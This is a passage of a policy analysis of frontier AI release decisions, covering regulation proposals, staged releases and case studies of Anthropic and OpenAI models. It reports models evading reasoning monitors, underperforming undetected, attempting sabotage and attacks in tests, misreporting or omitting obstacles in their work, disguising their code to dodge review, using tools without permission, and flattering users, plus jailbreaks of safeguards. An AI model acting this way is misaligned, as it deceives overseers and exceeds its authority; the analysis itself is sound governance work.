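By September OpenAI was asking Congress for binding rules before the end of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. This sounds stronger than the June plan, though someone would need the authority to block a release. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* again proposed that public institutions evaluate models before deployment.

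On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would let developers pass each successive capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is a strength, but OpenAI doesn't say who would judge the proof or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway.

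OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. A regulator relying on perplexity alone could miss improvements developers make after the main training run.

#### The objections

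Critics close to the White House say the large companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Anthropic's size limits would exempt nearly all small firms, and OpenAI wants the rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models. These exemptions would address much of the complaint. But a growing firm would still have to pay the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor, and it would face standards and tests that the incumbents had helped write.

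OpenAI also says the rules should not restrict open models. Exempting them would protect a source of competition, but a complete exemption would be a mistake because developers cannot recall a model after releasing its weights.

The danger of political misuse is at least as serious. A government that can block a model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or reward one that cooperates. Semafor notes that the administration cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in the same months that it was in a legal dispute with the company over the military's use of its AI. The security concern may have been entirely genuine, but outsiders had little means of telling without a published standard.

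Amodei would restrict the power to the four named risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The choice of agency could also help. Ball, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, prefers mostly unclassified testing by CAISI, a civilian body, and worries that secret tests could turn into a permit system. But some results, such as a working method for making a pathogen, have to remain secret. An agency could still publish its standard, its decision and its general reasons, and let a court see the rest.

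Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Zvi worries that a company could satisfy a duty to write risk reports without being candid, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would still require case-by-case judgements about dangerous models unless someone could define "too powerful" in advance, and that definition would need thresholds and tests.

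The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, falls between these positions. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes steep daily fines for violations. The department could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it. That would stop officials from extending their power on their own, but it would also leave the compute threshold in place long after more efficient training had made it obsolete.

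Amodei's November proposal would also leave courts able to hold a company liable after release for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, even if it had complied with every safety rule. A regulator's approval would therefore not protect a developer that knew about a danger its evaluators had missed. States could also set stricter rules in most areas.

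## Case evidence on partial and conditional releases

Developers usually have options besides fully releasing a model or withholding it. In most of the cases below, they released a model to some people first, or with some of its abilities switched off, and widened access later.

### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, based the levels on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

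| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that grows in planned steps | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a simple interface to the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use through an interface for programmers, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | A copy of the model, without some components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
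| Fully open | The model and all its components | BLOOM |

More open releases make a model easier for outsiders to audit and study, but they give the developer less control over it. A developer can cut off users on its own servers, and it can monitor API customers and limit their requests. It can hardly track a model once people have downloaded it, and those people can disable the model's content filters. Solaiman also warns that more closed releases give a few rich companies power over how AI develops and whose interests it serves.

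The six levels answer different questions, though. "Staged" describes when access grows, while "API" describes how people reach the model. Solaiman treats the vetting of users as a further choice, which a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. A protocol can keep these questions apart by treating a release as five settings:

- *Who gets access*: the public, paying customers, or named organisations.
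- *Which capabilities are on*: what those users may do, such as write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).
- *Which safeguards run*: the filters, refusals and identity checks that enforce those limits.
- *What the developer monitors*: which requests and actions it logs, for how long, and who looks at them.
- *Whether the developer can withdraw access*: from everyone, from one group, or not at all.

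Alder could give fifty firms a version of Alder-3 that writes exploits and log everything they do with it, while giving the public a version that refuses to write exploits. Both versions would run on the same weights through the same API, but they would carry very different risks. The last setting limits the other four, because if Alder publishes the weights, users can choose those four for themselves.

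### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text. It had built four sizes but published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It kept the larger ones from the public because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

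OpenAI wanted time to study the smaller GPT-2 models before it published the larger ones, and to give others time to adapt. Four research groups worked with OpenAI under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One group studied how terrorists might use GPT-2, and another studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation. OpenAI also monitored forums where people had organised disinformation campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing the model but no sign that anyone was building tools to do so. It thought press coverage of the announcement had caused most of the discussion, which had died down by May.

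This was a sensible way to gather evidence, but it had no clear stopping rule. Solaiman and colleagues explain the later steps by citing the lack of visible misuse, the model's useful applications and the lessons from partners. None of these is a threshold that the next model size could have failed to meet. As they acknowledge, the lack of visible misuse was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because state-backed groups don't discuss their plans on public forums.

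The delay also became less useful as others built similar models. Students at Brown University published one, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich also built one but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. A developer that holds back a model should therefore reconsider whenever someone else releases a comparable one, because the delay may then only keep the model from honest users.

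### Open weights

OpenAI could not have taken back any stage of the GPT-2 release, because people had downloaded the models. The same was true of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, whose weights it published in August 2025. It did not publish the training data, but anyone could run and modify the models, so it had no later stage or wider group of users to plan for.

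With open weights, the developer therefore has to judge the model as if its safeguards were off. OpenAI did this by fine-tuning the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even this version stayed below its High threshold. This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses dangerous requests. But the result depends on the fine-tuning methods available at the time, and someone may find a better one two years later.

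Solaiman calls vetting the people who download a model an unreliable technical barrier because they can pass the weights on, although vetting still makes sharing harder. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

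In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day flaws (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and browsers, without human help. Anthropic reasoned that the same ability would speed up attackers if everyone had it, so it gave defenders access first.

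The restriction had support outside the company. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that it sounded necessary to him because software makers needed time to prepare before similar abilities became common.

Anthropic would widen access only after it had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. It didn't specify how the safeguards would be tested or who would decide whether they were sufficient, so an outsider could not have predicted whether this would take two months or two years.

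The decision to restrict the model also came from outside Anthropic's written rules. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision was not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks by users. Anthropic deserves credit for going further than it had to, but the policy would not have made a less careful executive do the same, and nothing obliges Anthropic to repeat the decision with its next model. If a danger is serious enough to keep a model from nearly all customers, the protocol should cover it.

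### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade.

Anthropic blocked Fable's users from getting the model's help with cybersecurity and with most biology and chemistry. It also tried to stop distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. Classifiers detect these requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It deliberately set the classifiers too broadly because it wanted to release the model soon, and it planned to narrow them as they became more accurate.

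The evidence for these safeguards was fairly good. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every such trick, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough for its staff to catch. It therefore also required all traffic on both versions, including business customers', to be stored for 30 days.

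At launch, Fable had another safeguard that made its answers less effective, without telling users, when they asked for help building frontier language models. The Interconnects blog post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this market entrenchment and objected that AI researchers could no longer trust the model. Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a classifier that switches these requests to an Opus model and notifies the user.

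Anthropic set the limit because rivals might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. That risk is real, but the limit also protected Anthropic's lead, so someone with no stake in sales should have to approve such limits. Hidden limits also make outside testing unreliable, because testers can't tell whether a model is unable to do a task or has been restricted from doing it.

#### The suspension

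On 12 June, three days after Fable's general release, an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using the model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the Department of Commerce as the source of the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

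The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back, but other researchers could repeat the comparison if they had Amazon's prompts.

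Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable's users got access back the next day. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

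Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be before someone should withdraw the model. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It asks four questions about a jailbreak:

1. How far does it take the attacker beyond existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
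4. How easily can someone else find it?

Amazon's finding would score low on the first question if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same work. A developer could also use the score to choose its own response. It might improve its filter if the score is low and suspend the model immediately if the score is high.

The order also exposed a gap in Anthropic's controls. A developer can withdraw access from one group only if it knows who belongs to it. Anthropic didn't know this, so organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their software lost access along with everyone else.

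In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it designed to block the same potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5 but to allow some searching for vulnerabilities.

### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

| Date | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
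| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical capability | Paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls; monitored every use of Astra as an agent |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements for its large training runs were in place | Restarted a large run for future versions, which it had held back |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers |
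| 3 September | The model was ready | Began the release |

The Critical rating rested on more than test scores. When experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also reported that Astra used two zero-day flaws during a benchmark meant to test it on known ones.

OpenAI set separate access schedules for GPT-6 Astra and for its most dangerous functions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days. A small group of testers got access for advanced cyber work first, and members of another programme, Daybreak Blue, would get it later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking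 risks in check* says that at launch the model would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but would not create exploits. OpenAI stated the order in which groups would get the advanced functions, but did not specify any result that the first group had to produce before the second could join.

The framework's rule on halting development at the Critical level did not stop all work on Astra. OpenAI paused some of it, continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, and then declared the safeguards sufficient. This may well comply with the rule, but OpenAI judged its own compliance. Neither its post of 1 September nor its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, names who approved the launch or mentions the Safety Advisory Group.

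The evidence that the safeguards worked was mixed. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 8.5 per cent still got past the model's own refusals. Classifiers and account monitoring provide further safeguards, so a release decision should depend on how many attacks get past all three. OpenAI did not report that number in its post.

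OpenAI also had to guard against Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. In a simulated hacking test, it gave models a very hard task and deliberately left them a way to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. As a second layer of protection, automated monitors read Astra's reasoning and stop suspicious actions. But OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

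OpenAI points out that Astra did this under instruction, and that in its other tests Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but the two layers are less independent than they look. A model that can underperform undetected could pass the trap test for the wrong reason and then get past the monitors too. I would want a release protocol to require the developer to state what other evidence supports the launch if neither layer works as expected.

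### When a limited release gets a lighter review

A company may test a model less thoroughly if only a few organisations will use it. In one footnote of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic described its decision "to release the model to a small number of partners". In another, it explained that it had renamed a section previously called "Release decision process", partly because "the model has not been released." The second footnote uses "release" more narrowly. If a protocol defined the word that way, giving a powerful model to dozens of companies might not count as a release.

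Anthropic still published a long system card for Mythos Preview, but its choice of words changed what the review covered. When Fable 5 went on general release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) added two ways a misaligned model could cause harm, which were undermining research at other large AI developers and undermining decisions within major governments. Anthropic had not counted either for Mythos Preview. Leaving out the first was a little lenient, since by June its Glasswing partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all develop AI models. Perhaps Anthropic assumed that these partners would keep the model away from their AI researchers, but a reviewer should have asked whether they would.

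The number of customers can also be far smaller than the number of people with access. Suppose each of Alder's fifty firms gives 200 employees a login, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking it. The chance that at least one login leaks in a year is about 63 per cent. A leaked login would give access to a more dangerous version of the model, because vetted firms get it with fewer safeguards.

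Limiting a release to fewer customers does not reduce the risk that someone steals the weights. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance through such a theft. Before a limited release, a developer can reasonably skip tests that concern ordinary users, such as how the model talks to teenagers, but it should still test what a malicious actor could do with the model and how the model behaves with access to a partner's systems.

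### Widening access is a new decision

A safety case for releasing a model to fifty firms doesn't cover five hundred, because the additional firms may have weaker security or use the model differently. Anthropic planned to keep adding Mythos 5 partners and then open a programme to which cybersecurity organisations could apply. If a developer treats each addition as routine administration, its model could approach general release without anyone deciding that it should.

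Access can also widen without new users. When Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search for more vulnerabilities than Fable 5, it gave existing customers a capability it had previously withheld. A company that adjusts a filter to reduce false alarms does the same on a small scale. The change may be sensible, since overly strict filters block useful work, but the adjusted filter needs new tests against attacks. A product team that hears hundreds of complaints about false alarms and none about undetected attacks will tend to loosen the filter too far.

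A release can be staged for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. For example, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for two weeks, remove it, and restore it when the company had enough computing capacity. A protocol should require staff to write down what each stage is meant to test. If a stage tests only whether the servers can handle demand, moving to the next one is no evidence that the model is safe.

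Approval of one version of a model doesn't carry over to the next. OpenAI judged the safeguards on Astra sufficient in September but held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in the autumn.

### Risks before any release

A model can cause harm inside the company that built it, where it may have access to source code, internal systems and the training of other models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged in writing that the risk of unauthorised actions by Astra applied to internal development as well as external deployment.

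Anthropic's records from internal use of Mythos 5 include some less dramatic failures. In one case, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another, it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Neither failure required customer access, and the second is particularly worrying because the model was trying to get around a safeguard.

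Anthropic and OpenAI now check a model before staff can use it widely. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review for the first time with Mythos Preview. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, about six weeks before the partners got it. OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before internal use.

A one-day check will miss rare failures, for the same reason that Alder learned so little about heavy daily use from 1,000 clean test tasks. Longer testing would help somewhat, but starting with few permissions and adding more as the record grows makes more sense. This is a staged release inside the company, and it needs the same written conditions as an external one.

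Late discoveries are another reason to keep reviewing a decision. Anthropic admitted that it found mistakes late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and trust its monitoring too much. By then its staff had probably been using the model for weeks. Anyone who approves internal use on early evidence should have to review that decision when the evaluation is complete.

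### The advantage to selected partners

Partners in a limited release get a general-purpose model that their competitors cannot buy. A bank in Project Glasswing might find the flaws in its systems months before a rival does. If nobody checks, the bank could also use the model for ordinary software work. Solaiman observes that gating leaves critical decisions to the deploying company, which adds to the concentration of power. A partner that wants to keep its access may also hesitate to criticise the developer in public.

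Anthropic's answer is that people without access to Mythos benefit too. When a company repairs a flaw in a widely used browser, all of the browser's users become safer. Giving the model to everyone on the same day would be fairer in a sense, but attackers would get it before companies had fixed any flaws. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders need time to fix many and persuade users to install the updates.

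I find the defensive argument convincing for the cyber functions and much weaker for everything else. There is no security reason to give only a few large companies the best available model for drafting contracts or designing software. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to defensive cybersecurity, which in principle prevents this, but only a check of the logs would show whether partners complied. The public got most of the model's other abilities about two months later with the release of Fable 5, and a longer head start would have been harder to defend.

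The defensive benefit also depends on choosing the right partners. A small team that maintains a free program used by millions of people may need early access more than a large company with its own security department. The 2021 report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board would bring in a wider range of users, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access for reporting unflattering results. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness in Fable even though their employer was a Glasswing partner, but Amazon can risk annoying Anthropic more easily than a small charity can.

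A board could slow down urgent access, would need technical expertise, and might struggle to stay neutral when governments take an interest. Anthropic expanded access to Mythos in consultation with the US government, which in late June allowed selected American organisations to regain access before foreign partners. A hospital in Lyon runs much of the same software as one in Boston, so the defensive argument doesn't justify treating them differently. Officials may have had security reasons for preferring organisations within American jurisdiction. Even so, a protocol should require a written reason for excluding a qualified defender, whoever makes the choice.

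### Two decisions about one model

The record below uses the format of Alder's decision record to describe Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Anthropic launched them. A dash means that neither Anthropic's launch post nor the system card's account of the risk assessment process includes the information.

| Item | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Final version of the new model | The same weights |
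| Decision on 9 June 2026 | General release | Partial release |
| Who gets access | The public, through Anthropic's apps and API | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| Safeguards | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and, in a hidden form at first, frontier AI development | Cyber safeguards lifted |
| Monitoring | All traffic kept for 30 days | The same |
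| Stated reason | Wide benefits, with safeguards robust enough for the public | Defence of critical software |
| Who settled the risk finding | Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who approved the release | — | — |
| Dissent | — | — |
| Condition for widening | More accurate filters, with no target | Consultation with the US government, with no stated criteria |
| Who can withdraw access | — | — |
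| Expiry | — | — |

The Responsible Scaling Officer decided how the new model changed Anthropic's latest risk assessment. That is an important part of a release decision, but someone still had to decide that the remaining risk was worth taking, once for the public release and once for the partner release. If the same person approved both, it would be useful to know whether they considered them separately, because evidence that Fable's cyber filters work doesn't apply to Mythos users, who don't have those filters.

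Anthropic asks its staff for feedback before the officer decides, so somebody may have objected even though the entry for dissent is blank. The entry for withdrawal is also blank, which became important within three days, when Anthropic had to shut down both versions at once. An executive could presumably have ordered that shutdown without a written rule. A rule would matter more if the safety team wanted to suspend Fable and the product team didn't.

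The record will also need a third column for the version Anthropic planned to give selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. Anthropic called this version Fable 5 in one part of its launch post and Mythos 5 in another. A biologist and a security engineer could therefore both say they use "Mythos 5" but have access to different dangerous capabilities, so whoever approves the biology version should list its safeguards one by one.

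## Case evidence on releases stopped, delayed or made outside the procedure

Developers have sometimes launched a model before their reviewers approved it or despite testers' doubts. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held models back. Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, which have the records but also reputations to protect. Named witnesses risk their own credibility, though they may have seen only part of what happened. Unnamed sources can reveal things that nobody would say openly, but readers can't judge their knowledge or motives.

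### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Late that year, months before GPT-4's public launch, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. He had heard from others that Microsoft lacked the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft corrected its statement and confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

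The company's denial was therefore wrong, and the second-hand account was right on the main point. The spokesman may have been misinformed. That would also be worrying, because it would mean Microsoft couldn't easily find out which model it had given to the public a year and a half earlier.

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. In her account, Altman also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Her account is weaker evidence than Microsoft's admission, but if it is accurate, one request for documents was enough to reveal that two approvals were missing.

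The joint board's rules are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they covered small tests. Microsoft's staff may have considered this test an experiment rather than a release, but Bing users still received the model's answers. The board also had no practical way to stop Microsoft from running the model in its own product. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to prevent a wider launch once it found out about the test.

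### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI ran its usual checks on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, released it, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published a detailed account of the release on 2 May. Its checks before launch included standard tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and a small trial with ordinary users. The test scores were good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. It launched the new version because of the test scores and the user trial results, and later called this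 the wrong decision.

The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem. People often enjoy hearing that they are right, so when asked which version they prefer, they may choose the one that flatters them. Testing more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain. The experts' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence of the problem.

OpenAI handled the withdrawal much better than the launch. The update reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could make these changes because it ran the model on its own servers.

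OpenAI then changed its procedure. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block one. Testers' impressions could block a launch even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also planned tests for sycophancy and an early trial for volunteers. These rules would have given the uneasy testers' concerns much more weight, although someone would still have had to decide whether those concerns were serious enough to block the launch.

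Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The account is unusually candid, in that OpenAI admits it overrode its own testers. But OpenAI wrote it after the public had seen the fault, and didn't name the person who decided to launch.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and attacked it to look for failures.

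Within days of the launch, people could use the "experimental" model for free in Google's app, which is a general release in the ordinary sense of the words. If the card is due only at "general availability", and the company decides when that begins, millions of people can use a model before its card is due.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit the year before. Google replied that it was meeting them. The commitments called for transparency but didn't set a date for a model card, so both positions were arguable. California's SB 53, which became law the next month, avoids this ambiguity by setting a deadline.

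The public dates in this case are undisputed, but they don't show that Google skipped an internal approval. Staff could have completed all testing and sign-offs in March and then taken three weeks to write the model card. The delay harmed outsiders, who had to decide whether to rely on the model before they could read the evidence.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had intended to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation or tell users accurately enough what work it had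 done.

Jain also described a trade-off between persistence and overreach. OpenAI wants a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models. Suppose a customer asks Alder-3 to repair a program, and the final check needs a password that she hasn't supplied. A lazy model would give up, while an overreaching one would search her computer for the password and use it. She would want the model to stop and ask, but training that punishes giving up can also teach it to find and use the password. If the model then reports only that the repair passed the check, she won't know that it used the password without asking.

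The Journal's account was harsher than OpenAI's. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report, cites the Journal's claim that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, also citing the Journal, adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services without permission, even when this could be unsafe. Jain's quoted statement doesn't mention deception. A model can misreport its work because it summarises badly or because it has learned that hiding a failure earns a better score, and the second problem is much harder to fix.

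#### Whether a published threshold required it

No published capability threshold required OpenAI to hold the model back, because none of the ratings in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework depends on whether a model asks permission or reports honestly. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had linked its concern about the first GPT-6 Astra to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which anyone could look up.

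The framework might have led to the same decision indirectly. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable at hacking as its predecessor, OpenAI needed safeguards that would work even if the model itself misbehaved, and a model that habitually exceeded its authority would weaken the argument that they were adequate. The promises OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update fit the decision more closely, because they made deception and unreliability grounds for blocking a launch. But they set no pass mark, and Jain's statement refers only to an "extremely high bar".

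Academics who welcomed the decision raised the same difficulty. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, pointed out OpenAI had not publicly defined scope and authorisation. He wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

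Jain explained the decision, but the press reports don't show who made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. The company may have been routinely applying an internal standard, or an executive may have made a judgement in a month when the company was under pressure over reports of misbehaving agents. Those explanations would lead to different predictions about the next model.

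#### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI kept the underlying model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to find the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

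Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects. The system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work."

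This looks much like one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have greatly improved the model since September, but not enough to match GPT-6 Astra in this respect. Or it may have accepted in November a level of performance it had rejected in September. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough to pass or OpenAI lowered the pass mark.

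The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its good results harder to trust. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and it was the first model the company released with a High rating for self-improvement. None of these ratings stopped the launch, because OpenAI's framework allows release when the safeguards are good enough. The framework has no threshold for the fault that stopped a launch that autumn.

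### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. The essay also described limits on internal use, a waiting period for new models and a delay in training the next one. Several news reports treated these measures as one, although they apply to different models and end at different times.

| Measure | Stated reason | When it ends |
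|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers have improved; no date |
| Limited staff use of one frontier model | More testing; stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January | Better security for the weights; better alignment | After at least six weeks, or later if progress is unsatisfactory |
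| A wait before a model that advances the frontier helps to make future models more capable | A first step towards a limit on AI that improves its successors | 14 days after training |

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to the release, but the passage it quotes from Amodei gives no length for the release pause. The difference matters to customers because the release pause keeps finished models from them now, while a model that starts training in January would not have reached them before Christmas anyway.

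Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic was using the time to move staff and build better protections. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

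#### A pause without a pledge

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it paused and described the pause as voluntary. This is some evidence that Anthropic will hold back a finished model even when no rule requires it, which critics of the February change had reason to doubt.

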